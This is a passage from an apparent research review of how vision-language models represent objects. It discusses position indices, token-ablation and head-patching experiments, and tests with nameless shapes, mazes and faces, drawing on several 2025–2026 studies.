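A position ID doesn't name a category. The vector $D$ averages over colours and shapes, and the probe directions transfer between sets of photographs of different objects. A model could in principle use the same index for a gadget that nobody has named, and so represent it without a category label. These experiments don't test that, because every object in them has a familiar name. They also don't show that the model represents objects before their names. The last word's vector contains a position before it contains a colour, but LatentLens already found names in the visual tokens at the first layer.

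It is harder to tell whether the index stands for the square or for the left-hand side of the picture, because the two coincide in all the interventions above. $D$ is an average difference between two *places*, so swapping indices and swapping places are the same edit.

The strips suggest that the signal tracks places rather than objects, since we wouldn't expect an index for the square to appear in the empty background above it. In Gemma-3-4B, the strips are already present at the encoder's input, before any attention layer, so this part of the signal can only be the position vector that the encoder adds to each patch. Qwen2-VL-7B's encoder has no such vector, and the strips form over its first five to ten layers.

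But the index reflects more than an object's coordinate. Assouel and colleagues placed groups of four shapes in different corners of a 3 by 3 grid, so that the central cell was the bottom right of one group and the top left of another. In Qwen models, the last word's vector mainly reflected the object's position within its group, though this preference was weaker in LLaVA models. Cui and colleagues similarly shifted a row of three squares so that one spot held the rightmost square in one picture and the leftmost in another. By layer 10, a linear probe could classify squares as left, middle or right in both layouts with over 99% accuracy in both encoders they tested, so the patches reflect where the other squares are. However, the probe could succeed without a separate mark for each square if a patch contained its own coordinate and the row's overall shift, because it could subtract one from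 the other.

"Leftmost" depends on what else is in the picture, but it still describes a place. Assouel and colleagues point out that position vectors alone don't explain how patches of one object come to share an index, or how heads learn to use it, so the mechanism isn't trivial. Models use place to find an object's features, and choosing the wrong index has a predictable result, so the index does well on the criteria of use and possible error. It does less well on individuation, because an index that separates two identical cars only by their places is still feature-placing.

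Overlapping objects would make a better test. If a green disc sits inside a red ring, both have the same centre and neither is further left, so an index for the centre's position could not tell them apart. If the model has an index for the ring, patches on the ring's left and right edges should share a component that the disc between them lacks, and swapping that component should exchange the two colours. None of these studies reports such an experiment. Assouel and colleagues varied the positions of their rendered animals but made sure that one was clearly leftmost, and Cui and colleagues spaced their shapes evenly. Cui and colleagues also applied their edit to photographs of one object in front of another, where it corrected 76% of Qwen2-VL-2B's errors, compared with 27% for random directions. However, the object behind often appears higher in a photograph, so a signal for position could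 also explain this result.

Moving objects would provide the clearest test of whether an index stands for a place or a thing. Pylyshyn's visual indexes stay attached to a thing as it moves. A researcher could show a model a video of two identical discs in which the left disc flashes, the discs trade places, and each disc has a differently coloured dot in the last frame. They could then use the index that the model assigned to the flashing disc to retrieve features from that frame. An index for a place would retrieve the dot on the left, and an index for a thing would retrieve the dot on the right. All the experiments above used still pictures, so they didn't test whether an index follows a moving object.

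## Intervening to see which object information a model uses

A probe may find a dog's colour in the dog's visual tokens even though nothing later in the model uses it. Training changes a network only to improve its output, so it puts no direct pressure on the network to remove harmless information. The information may lie along a direction that later attention heads don't use, or the model may answer from a second copy elsewhere. To show that a model uses a representation, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the answer changes.

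### Wrong answers despite the right information

*Encoded but Unused* estimates how often VLMs answer a question wrong even though their visual tokens contain the right answer. It asks LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B questions such as "What is the color of the traffic light?" and gives them a list of possible answers. For each wrong answer, a probe tests whether the right answer is present in the visual tokens inside a human-drawn region around the object. The probe uses the logit lens to rank the words in the vocabulary for each token, and the token's score is the share of rival answers that rank below the right one. If "red" ranks above nine of ten rival colours, the score is 0.9. A small classifier then combines the scores from all layers, and a second probe checks for the object itself.

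The probes found the necessary information in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Since a probe can be wrong, the paper also derives a lower bound on the true share $\mu$:

$$\mu \ge 1-\frac{P(M=0)}{P(M_-=0)}$$

Here $P(M=0)$ is the share of errors in which the probe finds nothing, and $P(M_-=0)$ is the same share after the researchers add noise to the object. For example, if these shares are 16% and 70%, the bound is 1 − 16/70, or about 77%. The reported bounds are 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen.

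The bound assumes that when the information is missing, the probe finds nothing at least as often as it does on noisy objects. This could easily be false. A probe might rank "yellow" highly for any banana, whether or not the model has represented this banana's colour, and noise would remove the evidence that the object is a banana along with its colour. If the probe found nothing in only 40% of the cases where the information was missing, the bound in the example would fall to 60%. Some of the errors may also come from the labels, which were used both to train the probe and to score the model. To limit the number of options, the paper counts octagonal and diamond-shaped things as "triangular", so a model is marked wrong for calling a stop sign round and right for calling it triangular.

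As a check, the researchers increased attention from the text to the object's region in every layer. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had found the information and 12% of the others. The difference supports the diagnosis that the model had the information in the first group but failed to use it, though about three quarters of those errors remained.

Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, drew a similar distinction using only models' behaviour. They counted a model as recognising a moth, for example, only if it accepted the right name and rejected three wrong ones. Some models passed this test but still answered factual questions incorrectly, and some of those models answered correctly once the question included the name. Evidently, these models had recognised what was in the picture but could not use that recognition to recall the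 fact.

### The procedure

Most intervention studies combine several of these steps:

1. *Remove tokens.* Replace the object's visual tokens with an average visual token as they enter the language model. An average is safer than zeros, which would be unlike anything the model met in training.
2. *Shuffle tokens.* Keep the object's tokens but exchange their places, to test whether their arrangement matters.
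3. *Block attention.* In chosen layers, set the attention scores from later tokens to the object's tokens to minus infinity, so that nothing can flow between them.
4. *Patch heads.* Run the model on a picture with the object and on a copy with the object erased, then copy one attention head's output from the first run into the second.
5. *Run controls.* Do the same to equally many random tokens, or to heads that seem unimportant. The erased pictures also show how often the model names an object just because the surroundings suggest it.

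These methods can give conflicting results. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, compared two routes by which information about an object could reach the last token, where the answer forms. It could come directly from the visual tokens or pass through the question's tokens first. When Qwen3-VL-4B named objects, patching the question's tokens from a run with a different object had no effect at any layer, while patching the visual tokens changed the answer. The model therefore normally used the direct route. Yet blocking that route did not reduce accuracy, because the model could still answer using the route through the question's tokens.

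So if blocking a route doesn't hurt performance, the model may still use that route when it isn't blocked. A failed patch can also mislead. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) found that patching only the last token, a standard method for language models, left 90% to 98% of VLM outputs unchanged, and attributes this to visual information being distributed over many tokens. Cui and colleagues did change answers by patching only the last token, but only in later layers, so the result also depends on which layer is patched.

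### Removing an object's tokens

*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models* (Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig, 2026) makes the most complete use of these methods on single objects. The paper tests LLaVA-1.5 in two sizes and the newer InternVL-3.5-8B, which processes a picture both as a small overview and as several detailed tiles. Each model did two tasks on COCO photographs. In localization, it gave the coordinates of a box around a named object. The score is the share of boxes that overlap the true box by more than a threshold, averaged over thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. In classification, it listed the objects in the picture, choosing from COCO's categories.

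| Tokens removed | LLaVA-7B: box / name, % | LLaVA-13B: box / name, % | InternVL: box / name, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.3 / 58.1 | 47.0 / 65.3 | 72.6 / 83.3 |
| the object's | 5.9 / 19.4 | 7.4 / 31.4 | 11.3 / 33.2 |
| random | 35.1 / 56.6 | 45.3 / 63.9 | 70.5 / 83.0 |
| highest gradients | 15.8 / 44.0 | 13.1 / 49.2 | 16.2 / 71.0 |

In LLaVA, each kind of removal took out 8% of the visual tokens. In InternVL, the object covered roughly 10% to 13% of each view, and the removals in the two comparison rows took out 16% of the tokens. The last row shows the effect of removing the tokens that a gradient-based method rated most influential for the answer, and even this had less effect than removing the object's own tokens. Removing the few tokens with unusually large vectors, which other researchers suspect store information about the whole image, made almost no difference. Repeating the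 experiment on Pascal VOC gave similar results.

The models still got between a fifth and a third of the names right after the object's tokens were removed. Models can guess some names from context, such as an oven in a kitchen. When the researchers erased objects from the photographs, the models still listed the missing object 27% to 45% of the time. To exclude such guesses, the researchers report keeping only pictures in which every model identified the object in the original but not in the erased copy. On those pictures, context alone is unlikely to explain the names that stayed correct, which probably depend on information that the encoder had spread to tokens outside the object. But it is unclear whether the table covers only those pictures, because the models named only 58% to 83% of the objects before any tokens were removed. If the filter had used the same question, that figure should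 have been close to 100%.

Removing only an object's inner tokens, which left a border one token wide, had little effect on performance. LLaVA-7B's localization fell from 35.3% to 31.7%, and its classification from 58.1% to 55.3%. The border contained more than half of the object's tokens, so performance may depend on the outline specifically or just on keeping a large share of the tokens. Removing the same number of tokens from the border, and leaving the middle, would show which explanation is right.

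InternVL receives an object's tokens in both an overview of the image and a set of tiles, so removing them from only one view can make it seem that the model hardly needs them to name the object. Removing them from the overview alone lowered InternVL's classification score by 9.5 points, and removing them from the tiles alone lowered it by 6.6. Removing them from both lowered it by 50.1 points, about three times the sum of the two separate drops.

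### What the scene adds to an object's tokens

Ablating one extra ring of tokens around the object reduced LLaVA-7B's localization further, from 5.9% to 0.7%. Tokens outside an object's outline evidently carry some information about it, as we would expect after many layers of attention in the encoder. Likewise, a token on a dog should carry some information about the lawn around it.

In *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models*, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026) tested how a scene affects the way models represent an object in it. They took pictures of 2,392 objects in indoor and outdoor scenes and replaced everything except the object with grey before the picture reached the encoder. They then compared the vectors of the object's own tokens with and without the scene. The average cosine similarity across layers was 0.57 in LLaVA-13B and 0.68 in InternVL-3.5-14B.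 The object's pixels were identical in both pictures, so changing the surroundings changed how the models represented it. The size of this effect is hard to judge without knowing how similar the tokens of two unrelated objects are, and some of it may come from the unusual grey background.

The models were more likely to correctly name objects whose tokens changed less, even after allowing for object size. The researchers describe such objects as carrying self-sufficient information. But this is a correlation, and a typical, well-lit bed might have stable tokens and be easy to name without one causing the other.

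Removing the scene also affected the two models differently. InternVL's accuracy at naming the object fell from 91% to 76%, whereas LLaVA's rose from 62% to 71%. Perhaps the other objects in the full picture interfered with LLaVA's choice, since it had to choose the target from eight options.

The models could often infer the hidden scene from a single object, even when they misnamed the object. In those cases, LLaVA chose the right scene out of eight 42% of the time and InternVL 31%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. So these models can use information from an object's tokens without first naming the object correctly. This is modest evidence that they use object information without category labels, because a patch of tiles suggests a bathroom whether or not the model represents the object the tiles belong to, and "bathroom" is itself a category.

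### Boxes that grow when objects do

Schaumlöffel and colleagues next asked how a model turns an object's tokens into a box. They copied random tokens from within the object into the places around it, so an eye might end up below a mouth. The predicted box grew in all three models. After one ring of copies, the predictions best matched the true box enlarged by one token on each side, and after two rings, the true box enlarged by two.

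The researchers call this *containerization*. On their account, the tokens of an object jointly define its extent, and their arrangement inside the boundary is largely irrelevant. They supported this by shuffling tokens:

| Tokens shuffled | LLaVA-7B: box / name, % | LLaVA-13B: box / name, % | InternVL: box / name, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.3 / 58.1 | 47.0 / 65.3 | 72.6 / 83.3 |
| within the object | 35.3 / 58.4 | 45.2 / 65.2 | 37.7 / 83.2 |
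| across the whole image | 1.9 / 62.4 | 0.3 / 67.0 | 4.7 / 81.2 |

The claim fits LLaVA but not InternVL, whose localization fell by about half when the tokens changed places within the object. The paper describes the drop as slight, which understates a loss of 35 points in the best of the three models.

One possible reason is that InternVL draws more precise boxes. A model whose boxes all passed the two lower thresholds and failed the highest would score 66.7%, so InternVL's 72.6% means that at least 18% of its boxes overlapped the true one by more than 0.9. LLaVA-7B could reach 35.3% with rough boxes alone. Shuffling moves tokens from the object's edge into its middle, which may destroy fine detail that LLaVA never used. Separate results for each threshold would test this. Another possibility is that shuffling moved tokens between InternVL's overview and its tiles.

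Even for LLaVA, the result shows only that the language model can do without the order of the tokens. The encoder may still have needed the arrangement of a dog's parts to produce those tokens. It processed the intact picture before the researchers moved any tokens, so a token from the dog's ear already reflected the rest of the dog. The same limit applies to the classification scores, which hardly changed, or even rose, when the researchers rearranged all the tokens in the image.

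Feature-placing predicts these results too. A model that represented only "dog-stuff here" at each place could draw a box around all the dog-stuff, and the box would grow if someone added more. The experiments can't distinguish this from a representation of one particular dog, because the researchers kept only pictures with a single instance of the category they asked about. A picture of two dogs close together would be a better test. If copies of one dog's tokens filled the gap between them, a model that represented the dogs separately should enlarge only that dog's box, while a model that represented only dog-stuff might draw one box around both.

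Drawing a box also requires information about position. Schaumlöffel and colleagues trained classifiers to predict each token's row and column, and found that this information had largely disappeared by the encoder's last layers. The language model then rebuilt it, with classifier accuracy peaking around layers 12 and 13 in LLaVA and layer 7 in InternVL. Cui and colleagues found that the encoder supplies the order of objects. These findings seem to conflict, but they can both be right, because a vector may contain enough information to tell left from right but not column 9 from column 10. The two studies also tested different models.

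### Separate heads for boxes, names and relations

Schaumlöffel and colleagues tested which layers of the language model use an object's tokens by blocking attention to those tokens from everything after the image, four layers at a time. Blocking reduced performance most in the early to middle layers of LLaVA and in the middle to late layers of InternVL. Both tasks depended on some of the same early layers, and localization also depended on later ones.

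They then patched individual heads, using 50 pictures and a copy of each with the object erased. They measured perplexity, which is higher when the model gives the right answer a lower probability, and calculated the share of the gap that each head closed:

$$\text{MF} = \frac{P_{\text{base}}-P_{\text{patched}}}{P_{\text{base}}-P_{\text{source}}}$$

If the perplexity is 5 without the object, 2 with it and 3.5 after patching, the mediation fraction is 0.5. Most heads scored close to zero. The few that scored higher were mainly in layers 11 to 16 in LLaVA and 16 to 22 in InternVL.

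The researchers conclude that localization and classification rely on largely distinct heads, since the top ten heads for each task had only two in common in LLaVA and one in InternVL. But the top 50 for each task had 20 in common in LLaVA-7B, while two random lists of 50 from that model's 1,024 heads would share two or three on average. The tasks therefore share many heads, even if each also has some of its own.

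Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, applied the same methods to spatial relations. They used 614 photographs of two objects and asked the model to draw a box around each one and to choose their relation from four options. LLaVA-7B chose correctly 24.8% of the time, which is no better than guessing, so its results can't show what relations depend on. LLaVA-13B managed only 40.2%. The case therefore rests mostly on Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

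| Tokens removed | Box for the target, % | Box for the reference, % | Relation, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 84.5 | 86.6 | 96.1 |
| the target's | 19.6 | 86.3 | 94.8 |
| the target's and one ring around it | 2.6 | 84.7 | 89.7 |
| equally many random tokens as in the row above | 83.3 | 85.7 | 94.5 |
| the reference object's | 84.3 | 25.6 | 95.8 |

In *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, removing an object's tokens ruined the model's predicted bounding box for that object but hardly affected its judgment of how objects were related. The paper concludes that a model needs only a coarse layout to judge a relation, not precise boundaries.

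That is plausible, but the model may have had easier ways to answer, because the experiment removed only one object at a time. If a photograph shows a cup to the left of a plate, the model could infer the cup's position from the plate alone. The background may also contain the answer, since Cui and colleagues found that tokens above and below an object reflect its place in the order. This would explain why removing the ring of tokens around an object did more damage than removing random tokens. Removing both objects and their surroundings would be a stricter test.

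Blocking attention to the objects' tokens in every layer did reduce accuracy on relations, and by more than blocking random tokens. This is odd if the model can judge relations without those tokens. One explanation is that replacing an object's tokens with identical average tokens leaves the object's outline, so the model could still tell roughly where something had been, while blocking attention would hide the outline too.

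The heads for boxes and relations overlapped less than those for boxes and names. In Qwen, the top 50 heads for boxes and the top 50 for relations had three in common, about as many as expected by chance, although two heads were in the top ten for both. But accuracy on relations fell sharply when the researchers switched off the heads that mattered most for boxes. Different heads can depend on each other's output, so a small overlap doesn't show that two tasks are independent.

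### Does the model name an object before locating it?

Schaumlöffel and colleagues argue that VLMs first identify an object and then find its extent. They base this on the order of the layers and on an experiment in which switching off the heads most important for classification greatly reduced localization accuracy, while switching off unimportant heads had little effect. If this order held generally, it would count against label-free processing, in which a model represents an object at an earlier layer than it represents the object's name.

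However, the order probably comes from the prompts. For localization, the prompt was "Please provide the bounding box coordinates of the", followed by the category name. A model can't box "the dog" without working out which tokens show a dog, so some form of identification has to come first, however the model represents objects. For the head patching, the classification prompt was "Is there a dog in the image?", with "dog" replaced by the relevant category. Both tasks therefore start by matching a word to part of the picture, and the heads they share may do only this matching.

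Salazar and colleagues found that a prompt can change how a model solves a task. With an open question, information about the object went straight from the visual tokens to the last token. When the prompt listed the possible answers, much of that information went through the words of the prompt instead, although accuracy was about the same. Rewording a prompt without changing the task or the form of the answer did not change the route in this way. Asking for a box without naming the object would change the task, so it might well change the order of processing.

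Some of the heads that scored well in the head patching may belong to a backup route, which affects the model's answer only when no other object is in view. Salazar and colleagues replaced a picture with noise and patched in the question's tokens from a run with the original picture. The model then named the object correctly in 82% of photographs and in all pictures of simple shapes, but patching the same tokens had no effect when another object was in view. Patching a head into a picture with the object erased is similar, since no other object is in view there either. Patching between pictures of two different objects would avoid this problem.

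Switching off the heads that matter for classification also can't, alone, show which task comes first. The researchers measured how this affected localization, but not how switching off the localization heads affected classification. If switching off either set damaged both tasks equally, the results would show only that the tasks depend on each other.

Finally, all these interventions start at the language model's input, where LatentLens can already read names, so they can't test whether the encoder has an earlier stage that represents objects without names. The encoder could group a dog's patches into one object even if the language model needs the word "dog" to find that group when the prompt asks for it. To test whether the name is necessary, researchers would have to refer to the object another way, such as by its location or movement, or use an object that has no name.

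## Testing with objects that have no name

A model that correctly picks out the same dog in two photographs may have compared how the dog looks in each, or it may have turned each image into the word "dog" and compared the words. Testing the model with an object that nobody has named can help distinguish these possibilities. The model then has no name to compare, although it can still use a description such as "a tangle with a point at the top". If it succeeds without relying on words, it is label-free in use.

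### How to make a nameless object

Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, used four sources of nameless things:

- Random shapes, which they call squiggles. A program picks $n$ anchor points at random and draws a smooth curve through them. More points make a more intricate shape.
- Random mazes with straight walls, which get more complex as the grid gets larger.
- Faces of people who don't exist. An image generator turned one picture of each face into four, with different poses, lighting and clothes.
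- Points on familiar objects. A bicycle's pedal has a common name, but few people have a word for the place where the handlebars meet the stem. The researchers sorted the marked points in SPair-71k, a collection of photograph pairs, by hand. This gave 11,362 questions about named points and 11,792 about unnamed ones.

The researchers compared the squiggles with ten common shapes, such as stars and circles, and the invented faces with celebrity faces made by the same image generator. All the faces came from one demographic group, so that models couldn't match them by sex or ethnicity. Because models differ in which celebrities they can name, the researchers asked each model to identify the person in four pictures of each celebrity, and counted the celebrity as known if the model got at least one right. InternVL3.5 recognised so few celebrities that they left it out of the face test.

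Ideally, the named and nameless objects would be equally hard to tell apart by appearance alone. This is difficult to arrange because a star and a circle are easier to tell apart at a glance than two squiggles.

### Vectors that outperform the model's answers

Shahgir and colleagues wanted to explain an earlier finding that VLMs often answer visual questions much worse than their vectors would allow. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared four VLMs that join different encoders to the same language model. Training had left the encoders unchanged, so each VLM used exactly the vectors its encoder produces alone.

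In the matching tasks, one picture has a marked reference point and a second has four points labelled A to D. The VLM has to give the letter of the point that corresponds to the reference point, so guessing would score 25%. To score the encoder alone, Fu and colleagues chose the option whose patch vector had the highest cosine similarity to the reference point's vector. They also gave each VLM a blank image to see how it answered without visual information.

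| Encoder | Same part of a similar object: encoder / VLM / blank, % | Same point in another view of a scene: encoder / VLM / blank, % |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 53.6 / 22.5 / 29.8 | 81.9 / 17.0 / 25.1 |
| ViT, class labels | 42.8 / 30.4 / 31.6 | 71.9 / 28.7 / 24.3 |
| CLIP | 38.4 / 29.7 / 29.8 | 53.2 / 18.1 / 24.5 |
| SigLIP | 39.1 / 30.4 / 31.5 | 63.2 / 24.6 / 24.0 |

The VLMs did about as well as they would have with no picture. Comparing vectors worked about equally well after the projector and through most of the language model, so the information wasn't lost in those stages. Fu and colleagues then trained one component at a time on 5,000 examples of each task, using the same number of adjustable weights for each component. On most tasks, training the language model helped most, so they conclude that it is the bottleneck. DINOv2 was the best encoder on five of their six tasks but never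 produced the best VLM. A VLM's wrong answers are therefore weak evidence about what its encoder represents.

*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (Liu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) compared LLaVA-OneVision-7B's answers, question by question, with the value vectors of its visual tokens, which are what attention retrieves from those tokens. When asked which of two paintings shared a third one's style, the model was right 53.8% of the time, barely better than guessing. In 33.3% of the questions, the value vectors gave the right answer but the model answered wrongly. The reverse happened in 6.0%.

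On 200 questions about matching parts of objects, the corresponding figures were only 7.5% and 2.5%, a net difference of ten questions. The gap varies between tasks and models. Liu and colleagues also put the object's category name before the picture, where it could influence the visual tokens. The vectors' score at matching parts rose only from 46.1 to 46.5, and a wrong name lowered it to 44.9. If names make a large difference to matching, they probably do so by changing how the model uses the vectors rather than by changing the vectors themselves.

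### Three ways of scoring the same question

Shahgir and colleagues propose that VLMs solve matching tasks by translating what they see into words. When a thing has a name, the model compares names. When it has none, the model still attempts a verbal description, which may be wrong. They tested this with the same four-option format, and scored each question in three ways:

1. *Direct answer.* They start the model's reply with "The correct answer is (" and let it supply the letter.
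2. *Step-by-step answer.* They ask the model to reason in text before choosing, and a separate language model extracts the chosen letter.
3. *Vectors.* They take the visual tokens in a square of 30 by 30 pixels around each marked point and choose the option whose tokens best match the reference's.

For the vector score, each reference token is paired with its most similar token in the option's square. In its usual form, this measure is

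$$S(R,O)=\sum_{i\in R}\ \max_{j\in O}\ \text{sim}(h_i,h_j)$$

where $R$ and $O$ are the tokens of the reference and the option. Shahgir and colleagues call this a representation probe, but it involves no training, so it can't have learned any categories. That makes it label-free in measurement. It also has two advantages over the model's answers. The researchers tell it where the five points are, while the model has to find the labels in the pictures, and they report the layer of the language model that scored best.

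The results for shapes were as follows:

| Model | Named shapes: direct / step by step / vectors, % | Squiggles: direct / step by step / vectors, % |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 54.1 / 97.3 / 100 | 29.0 / 27.3 / 74.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93.5 / 99.4 / 100 | 48.4 / 40.0 / 91.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99.7 / 99.9 / 100 | 57.1 / 37.7 / 86.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 50.6 / 70.5 / 98.9 | 30.5 / 32.3 / 91.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 72.7 / 91.8 / 98.5 | 40.2 / 42.9 / 89.3 |
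| InternVL3.5-2B | 46.1 / 76.0 / 92.0 | 26.1 / 27.7 / 77.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 66.4 / 89.9 / 89.8 | 27.7 / 27.6 / 86.8 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 55.1 / 90.9 / 89.5 | 32.6 / 31.4 / 90.4 |

Guessing scores 25%, so an accuracy of $a$ percent is $(a-25)/75$ of the way from guessing to perfect. On squiggles, Qwen3-VL-2B's direct answers score 29.0%, about 5% of the way, and its vectors score 74.2%, about 66% of the way. The vectors contain most of the information the task requires, but almost none of it affects the model's answers.

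The differences were smaller for points and faces. These are some of the models tested:

| Things to match | Model | Named: direct / step by step / vectors, % | Nameless: direct / step by step / vectors, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| points | Qwen3-VL-2B | 36.6 / 57.4 / 68.7 | 32.4 / 42.2 / 60.2 |
| points | Qwen3-VL-8B | 53.8 / 65.3 / 68.6 | 40.3 / 47.9 / 61.6 |
| points | InternVL3.5-14B | 31.9 / 43.4 / 56.4 | 28.4 / 36.5 / 53.8 |
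| points | Gemma-3-12B | 31.2 / 35.9 / 39.4 | 27.5 / 28.4 / 33.5 |
| faces | Qwen3-VL-2B | 77.1 / 59.2 / 97.2 | 41.1 / 37.4 / 70.8 |
| faces | Qwen3-VL-8B | 83.9 / 85.2 / 92.8 | 65.7 / 63.8 / 74.1 |
| faces | Gemma-3-12B | 50.4 / 48.6 / 51.8 | 36.5 / 34.2 / 42.1 |

The results for points support the hypothesis best. Qwen3-VL-8B's better way of answering scored 3.3 points lower than the model's vectors when the reference had a name, and 13.7 points lower when it didn't. For faces, the gap was nearly the same with a name (7.6 points) as without one (8.4 points).

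The vectors also did worse on the nameless things in every row of this table, so part of the drop in the answers may come from the nameless things being harder to tell apart, whatever words the model has. This is likely for the faces, because the image generator may already have learned what the celebrities look like and so have drawn them more consistently than strangers it was shown in a single picture.

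### When describing a shape makes the answer worse

Step-by-step reasoning lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on squiggles from 57.1% to 37.7%, while its accuracy on named shapes stayed near 100%. On a scale where guessing scores 0% and perfect accuracy scores 100%, its squiggle score fell from 43% to 17%. Most of the other models had little room to drop, because their accuracy was already close to chance when they answered directly.

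The models' written reasoning suggests why. In one example, Qwen3-VL-2B described a squiggle as a tangle with a "roof-like" top and looked for an option that fit the phrase. In another, where it had to match an unnamed point on a car, it described the reference as the top of the rear window, gave two of the four options that same description, and picked one of them. Pylyshyn identified this weakness in stored descriptions, which can fit more than one thing.

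Reasoning in words does not always help models with objects they can name, or hurt them with objects that have no name. It slightly helped Gemma-3-12B on squiggles and improved every tested model's accuracy on unnamed points, but it lowered Qwen3-VL-2B's score by 17.9 points on celebrities the model could name.

Shahgir and colleagues also used the logit lens, which reads visual tokens as words, to look for names inside the models. In Gemma-3-12B, a token on a star decoded to unrelated words until about layer 30, then to "triangle" and "pointed", and by layer 34 to "star". A token on a squiggle decoded to "legs". To measure how well such words distinguish two shapes, they collected the top word for each of a shape's tokens and calculated the Jaccard distance between the two sets of words:

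$$D(A,B)=1-\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

If a star's tokens gave "star", "pointed" and "line", and a circle's gave "circle", "round" and "line", the two sets would share one of five distinct words, for a distance of 0.8. In both models examined, the average distance was higher for named shapes and faces than for nameless ones from layer 4 onwards.

This confirms that the models' visual tokens contain more distinctive words for things with names. It doesn't show that the models represent squiggles less distinctly, because the lens can miss representations of things without names. It also doesn't show that the models used these words to answer.

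### Teaching names

A better test keeps the shape the same and changes only whether it has a name. Shahgir and colleagues taught Qwen3-VL-2B and Gemma-3-4B names for a set of squiggles, then tested the models on the matching task. The names were ordinary nouns ("brick", "anchor"), human names ("John", "Mary") or random strings such as "0QK2Z2". The training questions included "What is this shape called?" and "Which object is the arrow, A or B?" Each question used one picture with at most two shapes, so the models were not trained to match shapes across two pictures.

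| Names taught | Qwen3-VL-2B, % correct | Gemma-3-4B, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| none | 29.0 | 30.5 |
| random strings | 62.8 | 65.1 |
| human names | 70.2 | 41.0 |
| ordinary nouns | 86.0 | 50.5 |

All three sets of names helped both models. Qwen's written reasoning also changed: it now identified both the reference and option D as bricks, and answered D. With ordinary nouns, Qwen's answers scored higher than the 74.2% its vectors had scored before the training.

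The order of the name sets is harder to explain. The researchers suggest that name length may matter, since ordinary nouns take one token each and random strings take nearly five. That fits Qwen's results, but Gemma did best with the longest names.

The training also did more than attach words to shapes, because the vectors got better at matching at every layer in Qwen. Learning to name ten squiggles requires telling them apart, and that practice might have helped even without the names. A useful control would train a model on the same pictures with questions that require telling the shapes apart without naming them, such as whether two shapes in one picture are the same. Without this control, the experiment can't separate the effect of having a name from the effect of studying the shape.

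### Teaching comparison

Shahgir and colleagues then trained the same two models on the matching task itself, with 1,000 pairs of pictures of squiggles with 30 anchor points. They tested them on shapes that hadn't appeared in training:

| New shapes | Qwen3-VL-2B: before / after, % | Gemma-3-4B: before / after, % |
|---|---|---|
| squiggles, 30 points | 28.8 / 98.7 | 31.9 / 98.7 |
| squiggles, 50 points | 25.9 / 76.1 | 27.2 / 82.7 |
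| squiggles, 100 points | 28.7 / 61.4 | 27.0 / 63.2 |
| mazes, grid size 5 | 28.6 / 90.5 | 31.9 / 99.3 |
| mazes, grid size 10 | 24.0 / 62.8 | 28.0 / 81.1 |

The models can't have learned names for these shapes, because the shapes weren't in the training data, and the mazes don't resemble any that were. In Qwen, this training led to higher accuracy than training on ordinary nouns (98.7% against 86.0%), but the lens found less distinctive words for squiggles. Both results suggest that the trained models compare the shapes without using words.

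The training also improved results on photographs, but unevenly. Qwen's accuracy on unfamiliar faces rose from 41.1% to 60.4%. On SPair-71k, its accuracy rose by 15.7 percentage points for named points but only 5.7 for unnamed ones, while Gemma's rose by 9.4 and 2.1. If the models had learned a general skill of comparing things without words, we would expect accuracy on unnamed points to improve at least as much. Perhaps the training also taught them how the task works, including how to find the labelled points, and they then matched the named points partly by name.

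Shahgir and colleagues conclude that names are sufficient but not necessary for closing the gap between vectors and answers. Two models reached almost 99% on new squiggles without names for them. This is good evidence that names aren't necessary, and that a VLM can use its representations of objects without labels, at least after 1,000 examples of the task.

Names clearly help, but a model can have a name for something and still fail to match it. Gemma never scored above 65.1% with taught names, and Qwen3-VL-8B missed about a third of the points that already had common names.

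### A replication that disagrees about the cause

In *Seen but Unsaid*, Zhang (2026) repeated the shape test on six models, including Qwen3-VL-32B, using named shapes that matched the squiggles in size and line thickness. The models again did worse on the squiggles. Qwen3-VL-8B got 41% of the squiggles and 63% of the named shapes right.

Zhang mainly objects to the vector score. In his test, the matching shapes were identical apart from their position, and comparing the marked regions already gave almost perfect scores at the encoder's output. A high score on such shapes shows only that copies of the same pixels produce similar vectors. If the squiggles in the original study were also exact copies, as seems likely, the same applies to its 74.2% score. Choosing the best layer matters much less. When Zhang chose the layer on the test questions instead of on separate ones, similar scores for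 photographs changed by at most 1.8 points.

He therefore trained a linear probe on the vector at the last position, where the model forms its answer. Unlike the regional comparison, the probe has no help locating the points. On squiggles, it scored 64% for Qwen3-VL-8B, 23 points above the model's own answers. The gap between probe and answers was similar for named shapes, differing from the gap for squiggles by 1.8 points in this model and 2.8 in the 2B version. Names raised both the probe's accuracy and the model's, so on this measure the lack of a name doesn't explain why the model fails to use the information it has.

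The 2B model is a partial exception. After Zhang corrected for the model's tendency to favour certain letters, a 6-point gap remained for squiggles and none for named shapes.

Zhang's results also count against the claim that names are sufficient. He tested separately whether Qwen3-VL-8B could name the reference shape and whether it could find the letter of a named shape. Based on its success at these two steps, the model should have matched about 82% of named shapes, but it matched only 63%. In the original study, the same model matched 99.7%. Zhang used a different answer format and warns against comparing accuracies directly, but such a large difference shows how much these scores depend on the way researchers ask the question.

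Zhang also found evidence of comparison without names in a model without special training. Qwen3-VL-8B encodes each picture separately, so any comparison has to happen in the language model, through attention from the second picture's tokens to the first's. He identified 32 attention heads that do this and made them spread their attention evenly over the first picture. Accuracy on squiggles fell by 17 points, from 41% to about the level of guessing. Interfering with other sets of heads in the same ways lowered accuracy by at most 3.6 points. The model's modest success with squiggles therefore depended on attending to particular places in the first picture.

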